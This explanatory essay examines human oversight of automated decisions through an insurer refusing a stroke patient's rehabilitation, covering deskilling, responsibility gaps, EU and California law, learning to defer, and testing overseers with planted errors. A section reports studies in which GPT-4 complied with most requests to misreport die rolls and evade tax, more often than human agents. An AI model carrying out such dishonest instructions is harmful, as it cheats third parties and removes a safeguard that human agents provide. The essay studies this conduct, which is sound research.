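On this account, someone who supervises an AI agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare points of view and doubt what she reads. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As her judgement gets worse, she approves more. If developers treat her approvals as successes and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful checking even less likely.

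The insurer could create such a feedback loop without intending to. If it judged the system by how rarely reviewers overrode it, a summary that left out the husband's dementia would count as an improvement, because reviewers would have less reason to override the system.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research from several fields, including the colonoscopy study. One study, which they call initial evidence, found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Other research found that experienced programmers relied too much on agents when working in an unfamiliar programming language. As they describe it, much of this research concerns how people think and behave while they are using AI. A programmer who takes shortcuts with an agent may still be able to work carefully without one. Showing that the overseer herself has changed requires testing her without the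 system, so the colonoscopy study is more relevant than most.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect oversight to be difficult, but difficult work doesn't necessarily make people less skilled.

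To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, or rotate between doing it with and without assistance. The reviewer could spend one afternoon a week deciding requests from the full record, without seeing the system's recommendation. Bainbridge suggested something very similar, a period of manual control in each shift.

The colonoscopy study measured a technical skill, and the other research that Mitchell and colleagues describe mostly concerns attention and critical thinking. None of it measures whether people become worse at moral judgement. Humanising Machine Intelligence, a research programme at the Australian National University, is a partner in a project on whether "moral automation" will diminish people's moral skill. According to the project's description, automating tasks in other domains diminishes people's skill at them.

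The insurer could collect some evidence itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in a system's output to see whether the overseer catches them. The insurer could do this with invented refusals that a panel considers unfair. It could test supervisors and full-time decision makers at the start and again after a year, and compare how many refusals each group catches. If only the supervisors got worse, that would be fairly direct evidence of moral deskilling, though it would depend on the panel's idea of fairness.

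### How new professionals would learn

Even if a reviewer keeps her skills for life, she will eventually retire, and her successor may never have acquired them.

The article in Business Today argues that credit analysts and claims specialists used to develop judgement by doing the work, making mistakes and being corrected. This junior work is often automated first, so organisations remove the training that produces the experienced people they need to oversee AI. The article offers no data, but its reasoning is consistent with Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators. The Allegheny child-welfare workers who resisted faulty risk scores had also learned to read the records before the tool existed.

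Vallor's argument is strongest here because it concerns how people acquire moral skill. A junior reviewer might decide thirty routine requests a day and show the doubtful ones to a senior colleague. When she proposes to refuse the stroke patient's request, the colleague asks who will do the lifting at home, and she learns to ask this herself next time. If the system handles all the routine requests, she misses the ordinary cases and the colleague's question. Hovd could reply that the reviewer brings her upbringing to the job, but it is unlikely to have taught her how to read nursing notes.

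An insurer can partly avoid the problem by hiring doctors who have spent years with patients in hospitals, but only while hospitals still give young doctors enough decisions to make. Employers also have a financial reason to leave training to others, because an insurer that pays juniors to do work a machine could do may lose them to a competitor once they become good at it.

The article recommends rotating people through hands-on work, having them review cases in parallel with the AI, and letting them practise on cases with planted errors. A junior reviewer could learn to predict recoveries by comparing her answers with the system's, but she would still need to discuss the cases with a colleague to learn about fairness.

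### Moral exercises

In *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi propose training the moral judgement of people who develop or oversee AI. They describe three connected exercises for small groups, with examples from medicine.

- The group agrees on the values that should guide its work. Members first think about this individually and then discuss it together. A hospital team might choose truthfulness, attentiveness and loyalty to patients.
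- The group takes a particular case, decides what to do and asks whether everyone could follow the same rule. In one example, an AI system gives a patient a 90 per cent chance of an unfavourable diagnosis. The doctors might begin with "tell the truth" and end with a more specific rule about when to disclose that the diagnosis came from an AI system.
- The group discusses a case in which following its rule might do harm, such as giving bad news to an especially vulnerable patient. It can revise the rule or make an exception, but it must justify an exception by the values it agreed on at the start.

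The insurer's reviewers might agree on a rule that a patient goes to the clinic if her partner cannot lift her. They could then discuss a woman whose daughter is a nurse and lives next door, and another whose husband is strong but drinks. Different groups may reach different conclusions. Scantamburlo and colleagues accept this because they want people to practise moral reasoning together and take responsibility for it.

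When the researchers presented the proposal in 2023, the exercises had been tried in social services and criminal justice. The paper gives no results showing that participants made better decisions afterwards. The exercises had not yet been used with people who oversee AI, but the researchers hoped to develop this use through pilot projects.

The exercises provide some of the correction from others that Vallor considers essential, but she doubts that study alone can produce moral skill, or that even a simulation has enough of the detail and moral seriousness of real situations. The exercises also start from a case that somebody has already recognised as difficult, so they mainly train weighing and deciding. To practise noticing problems, the reviewers could each read twenty complete records of real patients, without being told which contain a problem, and then compare what they found.

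## Responsibility as a separate reason for keeping a person involved

Suppose a careful test showed that the insurer's system decides better alone than with the reviewer, even when she gets full credit for overrides made on good moral grounds. Complementarity would then be no reason to keep her. But the stroke patient could still object that nobody at the insurer has to defend the refusal. The claim that a person must answer for decisions is separate from the claim that a person improves them, and it may be true even where people make the decisions worse.

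### Nine roles for a person

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), three American law professors, complain that lawmakers often add a person to an automated decision without settling what that person is there to do. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after Fitts-style lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness without considering how the two will work together. The article lists nine roles the person might have.

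| Role | What the reviewer would do | Does success depend on better decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and adjust for this household | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over when the system breaks down | Yes, in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give the patient reasons that she can accept or contest | No |
| Dignitary | Treat the patient as a person and not as a record | No |
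| Accountability | Answer for the refusal | No |
| Stand-in | Show that the insurer has done something about the risks | No |
| Friction | Slow the refusals down | Not directly |
| "Warm body" | Keep her job | No |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | No |

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how different correcting errors can be from answering for them. It used software that accused people of benefit fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of accusations that a person had reviewed. If the two groups of cases were similar, the reviewers corrected many errors, but someone they had wrongly accused would still want to know who would answer for it.

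The roles that do not depend on better decisions are also easier to fake. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. They also warn that a person's explanation may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. A person's signature could therefore make a refusal look more legitimate without otherwise changing it.

A more specific version of the dignitary role appears in a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The review argues that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice must also be subject to the laws she applies. The doctor reviewing a case could one day have a stroke herself and depend on a similar policy, but the system could not. This reason for having a person decide would remain even if the system became more accurate.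 However, it applies only if she actually judges the case, which a doctor who signs in 1.2 seconds does not do.

### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between suitable alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who has control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

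Machines that keep learning while in use do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and makes an executive wait on the 34th floor for half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift's program had changed since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for what they do. Society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

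He rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check each result. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He says nobody would need the machine if every machine could come with an expert. The insurer does have an expert, but it bought the system because she cannot read everything. His objection still applies to the insurer, though less strongly, because the system would save little if she checked all its work properly.

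Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. The programmers designed it to make its own choices, the commander who sent it could not control those choices, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow believes that someone must be answerable for killing in war, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

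It is less clear that the insurer's refusal leaves a gap in responsibility. The system may have stopped learning before the insurer put it into use, and a committee chose the five-point threshold. If the refusal is unfair because the threshold is too strict, the members of that committee are responsible. If it is unfair because nobody considered the husband, responsibility depends on whether somebody should have. Many stroke patients are old and have old partners, so if nobody at the insurer asked who would do the lifting, they were careless and can fairly be blamed. There would be a gap only if no reasonable designer, committee member or reviewer could have foreseen the harm. More often, several people will each have had some control, and the patient will have trouble finding out who they are.

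Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new technological entities. People do adapt how they assign responsibility, but the patient benefits only if this leads her to someone who can explain the refusal, apologise or change the rule. She would get none of these if people merely blamed the system.

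Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply to Sparrow that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what a robot does. The insurer's chief medical officer could likewise agree in advance to answer for every refusal. This works for duties, because she can promise to explain the refusals, to compensate patients and to resign if enough of the refusals turn out to be unfair. It works less well for blame, because a promise cannot make her guilty of an oversight in which she had no part. Still, the proposal shows that a person can answer for decisions without looking at each one. An insurer that wanted the system's greater accuracy could let it decide alone and still give patients someone to hold to account.

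In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option seriously wrongs someone, and the person who makes them bears a psychological burden. Leaving such a choice to a machine can spare that person, but only if people accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result. An insurer with one free bed and two equally needy patients might have a case for doing this. It would have no such case for letting a machine refuse the stroke patient, because someone could have avoided wronging her by reading her record.

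### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little control over what happened. M. C. Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Crootof and colleagues add that the operator also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better able to prevent the accident.

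They give the example of the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which was in a fatal collision in 2017. Its crew could pass the steering between several touch screens, and the notice showing which station had control was so small that neither of two helmsmen realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

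Operators can end up in this position even when they are partly to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, in March 2018. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an employee at the wheel. The car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the impact, but nobody had programmed it to recognise pedestrians outside a crossing, so it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone.

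Prosecutors charged the employee and not the company. If she was watching her phone, she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had expected her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel through long stretches with nothing to do, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture.

The insurer could use its reviewer in the same way. If a newspaper reported the stroke patient's case, a spokesman could truthfully say that a licensed physician had signed the refusal, without mentioning that she had 29 seconds to do it. If she was on the loop, he could say that a physician had supervised the system.

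### When it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for a person's oversight to reduce risk:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it out.
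- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what the role requires.

On one account, a person is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. A reviewer who lets unfair refusals stand because she wants a bonus can therefore be useless as a safeguard and still be fully responsible for the refusals, and her intentions are a reason to blame her.

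When the reviewer is in the loop, she has a great deal of causal power because no decision takes effect until she signs. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. Approving is a pseudo-option if the insurer routinely reverses her approvals afterwards, but it is still a real option, though an unpleasant one, if a manager frowns on approvals. When she is on the loop, her power shrinks with every hour after the refusal goes out.

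Epistemic access is harder to ensure. A reviewer in the loop who has 29 seconds for each request does not learn about the husband's dementia, even though she signs the decision. A supervisor can learn about it only if she opens this request.

The reviewer's ignorance might also be her own fault, for example if she had six minutes for the review and spent them reading the news. Taken literally, the definition would excuse her because she lacked sufficient knowledge. A fairer test is whether she could have obtained it.

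Sterz and colleagues say that self-control fails if a job is so dull that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering. This is mainly a danger for supervisors, while reviewers who sign all day are more likely to be exhausted. Sterz and colleagues also count drunkenness as a loss of self-control, yet most people hold a drunk driver responsible because he chose to drink. So judging someone who lacked self-control also means looking at earlier choices. When a supervisor's mind wanders because her work is monotonous, whoever designed her job usually made the earlier choice.

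Her intentions are under pressure in both positions if the insurer expects her to protect patients and to keep costs down. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also correct unfairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

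Making people accountable can also change what they decide. Sterz and colleagues expect that someone who has to justify her conduct may pay closer attention. But if she must file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may let bad decisions stand to avoid the trouble. The insurer could reduce this effect by asking for a short reason for refusals as well as approvals.

By these standards, a reviewer can fairly answer for the requests she had time to examine, so one who is always rushed can answer for much less. Responsibility for the requests she signed without enough time to examine them lies mostly with the people who decided which requests would reach her and how many. Sterz and colleagues allow for this, because several people can meet the conditions for the same risk.

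### An experiment on feeling responsible

People's sense of their own responsibility may not follow these conditions closely. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone getting into difficulty. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI aid greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they were.

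People who could select only one action felt less responsible for their decisions than those who could choose from two, four or six, whose sense of responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The one-action group also made better decisions in the first nine videos, because the aid always left the correct action available. Limiting the choice to two or four actions did not significantly improve decisions.

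(The paper is inconsistent about the AI's share. Its abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change between conditions, but its results include a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six.)

The reviewer can either pay or refuse. If the result carries over to her work, having these two options is enough to make her feel as responsible as someone with more freedom, even if she lacks the knowledge to choose well. An insurer should therefore not treat its reviewers' sense of responsibility as proof of real control. Participants who were offered only one action could also reject it, much like a supervisor who can only stop a system, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. The participants were probably not experts in drones or oversight, and no real drone crashed, so professionals may react differently.

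### Control without approving each case

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) look beyond the individual overseer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They propose two conditions for "meaningful human control", which had become a common demand in the debate on autonomous weapons. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The second, *tracing*, requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and appreciate that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

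Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. To check tracking, the insurer could take the stroke patient's record and change only her husband's health. If she gets the same answer whether he is fit or has dementia, the system is not responding to a reason that the reviewer thinks important. Adding a reviewer who signs after 29 seconds would not help, because the answer would usually stay the same. But if the system passed every request with a sick carer to a reviewer who had time for it, the arrangement would respond to that reason, even if nobody reviewed most other decisions. Tracing requires someone, perhaps a committee member, to know that the system predicts only walking and to accept that they must answer for the refusals that follow.

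This account suits people on the loop or in command better than the four conditions do, because it counts control that somebody exercised months earlier. It is also harder to satisfy with a mere signature. But tracking requires somebody to have thought of the reasons beforehand, so a system that responds to dementia may still ignore a husband who drinks. It also matters whose reasons count. If the committee cared only about saving money, a system that refused as many patients as possible would track the committee's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require *moral* reasons, which excludes such a system, but somebody then has to judge which of the committee's reasons are moral.

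### Explaining a decision and finding who is responsible

Chiodo and colleagues argue that arrangements which make a decision easier to explain make it harder to say who is responsible for it. They use the theory of *oracle machines*, abstract computers that can send a query to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A query counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outcomes. This gives them three main arrangements:

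- In *trivial monitoring*, there are no real queries, and the person can only stop the process. The reviewer could block the refusal letter but could not turn it into an approval.
- In *endpoint action*, there is one real query at the end, and the person's answer is the result. The reviewer sees the percentages and decides whether to pay.
- In *involved interaction*, there are several real queries. The system asks the reviewer whether anyone at home can lift the patient, recalculates, then asks whether a paid carer is available, and so on.

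Involved interaction divides one opaque calculation into smaller ones, and the questions the reviewer answers between them partly show which factors the system is using. This makes the result easier to explain. But the reviewer's answers become so mixed with the calculations that it may be impossible to tell which step led to a bad result. With endpoint action, the calculation remains opaque, but everyone can see what the person contributed. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

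The trade-off is derived from a model rather than measured, and "unavoidable" seems too strong. If the insurer keeps a record of the exchange, it can repeat the calculation with one answer changed. Suppose the reviewer wrongly answered that the husband could lift his wife. If the system would have approved the clinic after a "no", her mistake made the difference. This method fails when a different answer would have led to different questions. After a "no", the system might have asked whether a daughter could help, and nobody knows what the reviewer would have replied. Good records can therefore reduce the trade-off, but less so in a long exchange.

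Endpoint action makes it clear who made the last choice, but that person may have lacked the knowledge to choose well, and blaming her for the whole result would make her a crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues warn against such scapegoating and suggest that courts could divide liability instead, following a 2006 decision by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. That decision concerned workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed the workers to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused the disease, so each employer had to pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for.

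Parliament changed this rule for mesothelioma later that year, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the employers at fault. A similar rule would serve the stroke patient better than proportional shares. The insurer would have to compensate her in full and could then argue with the software company over who should bear the cost.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if she explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.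 Automated decisions based on health data are more restricted, and generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

If the reviewer is on the loop, the refusal the system sends at 10:40 is very likely a solely automated decision. If she is in the loop, whether the decision is solely automated depends on what she does. Official GDPR guidance from 2018 requires oversight to be meaningful, not a token gesture, and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that Article 22 generally prohibits trivial monitoring in such cases, and that regulators currently accept endpoint action.

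In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to an organisation that did not make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant who was then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have the duties that come with a decision.

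This reasoning works against moral crumple zones because it places duties on whoever did the calculation. If an outside company ran the insurer's system and the reviewers almost always signed the company's recommendations, those recommendations might count as the decisions. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem by involving people more closely. But the lender would also have had to change its practice, because the court's test was how heavily the lender relied on the score.

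By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Its purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it rests mainly on the hope that people will improve the outcome. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each decision, so an insurer could comply with a supervisor on the loop. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

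Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these articles but little about the overseer's intentions. They also note that the list in Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. This omission matters in the stroke patient's case because the trouble began with an input field containing "lives with husband".

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and decisions by or for public authorities about who is eligible for health services. A private insurer's decision about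 one patient's rehabilitation does not clearly fall under either use, so Article 14 may not protect the stroke patient even after the duties apply.

Some rules reserve the decision for a qualified person. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120) has prohibited health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's doctor, as well as the patient's medical history and individual clinical circumstances.

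The prohibition does not stop software from approving care, so in California the insurer could let the system approve requests by itself but would have to involve the reviewer in refusals. A patient who is refused treatment could then complain about a named professional, whose licence could be at stake. The Act sets no minimum time for the review, though a court could ask whether a physician who spent a few seconds on a request had considered the patient's history. The court could also have to decide whether her husband's dementia is one of *her* "individual clinical circumstances".

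## Ways to bring human judgement into systems that act on their own

California requires insurers to involve a clinician in refusals on medical grounds. An insurer elsewhere may let its system send refusals by itself, and it then needs another way to apply human moral judgement to them. People can set limits for the system beforehand, have it refer selected cases to them, check samples of its work, or give patients and colleagues a way to object.

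### Setting limits in advance

The insurer's committee already does some of this when it chooses the five-point threshold, because it is deciding how much worse a wrong refusal is than an unnecessary stay. It could also state a purpose, such as getting the patient home safely, and forbid certain grounds for refusal. For example, it could bar the system from counting a husband as home support if the record describes him as ill. This rule would apply to every request, including those that arrive at night, and would take none of the reviewer's time.

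The committee can limit the system's actions as well as its reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "action control", as opposed to controlling only which data a system may read. The insurer's system might be allowed to read the nursing notes, estimate the chance of walking and send approvals, but not to send a refusal until it has checked the carer's health. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests that such guardrails may be needed where many AI agents interact and people may be unable to oversee them in real time.

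The usual objection to general rules is that they miss particular cases, such as the husband who drinks. The rule about ill husbands would also apply to a man with mild asthma who could easily lift his wife. The committee could instead write "anyone who cannot safely lift the patient", which treats both men correctly but leaves the system to work out who can lift whom. A language model might manage that, but vague instructions also let people ask for something improper without saying so.

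### Vague goals and dishonesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point reported, so overreporting earned them more. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

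| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| They chose example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar. Someone who turned the dial towards profit never had to write "if I roll a two, report a six". The committee would be in the same position if it told the system to keep spending sustainable without asking how. If it had to write "refuse below five points, whoever is at home", its members would at least see what they were asking for. However, honesty also fell among participants who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

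In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent or a language model. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work, human agents carried out 42 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In a tax game where the tax went to the Red Cross, human agents carried out 26 per cent and GPT-4 61 per cent.

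Replacing human reviewers with a system that acts by itself removes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the reviewers' accuracy. If a manager told twenty reviewers to find reasons to refuse everyone over 80, some of them would probably object or tell somebody outside the company, whereas the system may comply.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the language models' instructions. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the die rolls and came at the end of the user's own instructions. They found this discouraging because someone has to write such a ban for each task, while a general reminder about fairness would have been much easier to use widely. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may comply with dishonest requests less often. The stakes were also tiny, and participants gave their instructions alone, while members of a committee have to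 justify their wording to one another.

Limits set in advance miss unusual households if they are specific and give cover for bad intentions if they are vague. An insurer could therefore let the system approve on broad grounds, such as "this household could not cope", but refuse only on specific grounds that the committee had written down and published. Mistakes caused by vague wording would then mostly lead to unnecessary stays rather than patients being denied treatment. The other members would bear the cost of those stays, so the committee would still have to decide how much of it was fair to them.

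### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* is a method of training a model to hand a case to a person when the person is likely to decide it better. Escalating requests whenever the system is uncertain does not account for whether the reviewer would do any better. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the method, the model either makes a prediction or outputs "PASS", which leaves the decision to the person. Training improves the final decisions of the model and the person combined, rather than the model's predictions alone.

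Let *m* be the probability that the system decides a request wrongly, *h* the probability that the reviewer does, and *c* the cost of her time, measured in the same units as errors. The system should pass the request on if

*m* > *h* + *c*.

Suppose the insurer has 100 medically uncertain requests and 100 from patients with difficult homes, and the reviewer has time for only 100. The system is wrong on 40 per cent of the medically uncertain requests, and she is wrong on 45 per cent. For patients with difficult homes, the system is wrong on 15 per cent of requests and she is wrong on 5 per cent.

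| Requests the reviewer decides | Errors, medically uncertain | Errors, difficult homes | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| The medically uncertain ones | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| The difficult homes | 40 | 5 | 45 |

Results are worse when the system escalates the requests it is least certain about than when it escalates none. Learning to defer would send the human reviewer the difficult homes, even though the system is usually right about them.

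*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) uses samples of the expert's decisions to train a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case to the expert. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit of training the predictor to make up for the person's weaknesses instead of maximising its average accuracy. The insurer's system could then concentrate on medical forecasts and leave the homes to the reviewer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) deals with experts who can take only a limited number of cases, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts who change over time.

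For the insurer, the hardest part is the training data. The system can estimate *h* only from past requests for which it has both the reviewer's decision and the right answer. If the insurer takes its own five-point rule as the right answer, the system will learn that she is bad at difficult homes and will not send them to her. Using decisions she made in 29 seconds each causes a similar problem, because she seldom read the nursing notes at that speed and the data would show no kind of home on which she does better.

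The insurer would therefore need past requests that the reviewer decided when she had enough time, along with a panel's opinion on which decisions were fair. Both are expensive to collect. Charusaie and colleagues design ways to select the cases an expert should decide so that training needs as few of them as possible. This would reduce the reviewer's work but not the panel's disagreements.

### Whether a system can recognise a moral problem

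The system seems to need to recognise that the stroke patient's husband matters before it can escalate her request because of him. But the second premise of the complementarity argument is that machines lack moral judgement, which includes noticing such facts. If machines cannot notice them at all, the system will fail to escalate the cases that most need a person. If they can, the reviewer contributes less than the premise implies.

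A defender can reply that recognising a problem is easier than resolving it. A receptionist can tell that someone needs a doctor without being able to treat them. Fairly frequent mistakes are also acceptable in the receptionist's job, because an unnecessary appointment does less harm than a missed emergency. Suppose 20 of a day's 1,000 requests are problem cases, and an alarm catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980. The reviewer gets 114 requests and has about four minutes for each. About one in seven involves a real problem, which is far better than the one in fifty she would find by opening requests at random.

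Another reply is that a system that learns to defer need not recognise the moral reason at all. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* discusses experts who have information that the model lacks, and describes identifying when to defer without that information as the hard task. The insurer's system lacks the information a ward nurse will give by telephone, but it could learn that the reviewer often changes her mind after telephoning about patients over 70 who live with one other person. It would then pass such requests to her, even though nothing in the system represents the effort of lifting a paralysed adult.

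However, the evidence on language models does not fit the claim that recognising a moral problem is easier than resolving it. When Kilov and colleagues hid the morally relevant facts, some models were worse than lay people at noticing them, but no worse at reaching a conclusion. For those models, finding the problem was apparently harder than resolving it. The receptionist's task is easy because the patient tells her that he is in pain, whereas the stroke patient's record contains no complaint.

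A learned pattern also depends on what people noticed earlier. If the reviewers never asked whether a husband drinks, the system can't learn from their past decisions that drinking matters. The reply therefore works for problems people have already found many times, but fails for new ones. A defender of complementarity could accept this and weaken the second premise to say that machines can flag many familiar moral problems, while people weigh them and discover the unfamiliar ones. This is more plausible than the original premise, but it may stop being true if newer models become good at unfamiliar cases too.

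The reviewer could also choose the cases herself, if someone taught her where the system is weak. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, 2021) had online workers answer questions with help from an AI model. The workers first solved examples that the researchers had chosen to show when to rely on the model. Those who drew the right lessons performed better afterwards. A reviewer who had seen several cases in which "lives with husband" was misleading might open such requests without waiting for an alarm. But whoever chose her examples would already have to know about that weakness.

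### Reviewing samples and planting errors

Reviewing random samples can reveal weaknesses that nobody knew about. The insurer could draw 20 requests a day at random, including refusals that the system made with high confidence, and give the reviewer the full records. She would decide each request without seeing the system's answer, so that comparing their decisions would be a fair test of both.

Suppose a kind of unfair refusal that nobody has thought of affects one request in 200, or five patients a day. If the insurer samples 20 requests a day from all 1,000, it needs about 30 working days to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such patient. By then the system has wrongly refused about 150 people. If the insurer draws the 20 only from the day's 200 refusals, one in 40 of which is of this kind, it needs six working days, and about 30 people are affected in that time. Both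 estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the reviewer also has to recognise the problem when she sees it.

Sampling mainly helps later patients, because the committee can change a rule or the developers can retrain the system. Patients who have already gone home gain little unless the insurer reopens their requests. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of review *systemic oversight*, as distinct from *real-time oversight* of single outputs. It can also detect some kinds of unfairness that are invisible in any one case. A reviewer cannot tell from one refused request whether the system refuses widows more often than married women, but can tell from a few months of totals.

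If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in a month of samples, either the system is good or she is not looking carefully. The insurer can find out which by planting invented unfair refusals in her sample. If she catches 30 of 50 planted refusals, or 60 per cent, and also finds 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real ones among the requests she reviewed. This estimate assumes that real problems are as easy to see as invented ones, which may well be false, because whoever invents the refusals will tend to use problems the insurer already knows about.

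Planted errors exposed poor oversight in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The study of physicians and heart sounds was a similar test, though Neely notes that the study calls its evidence initial. Both studies show that tests can reveal a failure that might otherwise go unseen, but neither involved unfairness or showed that regular testing makes people better overseers.

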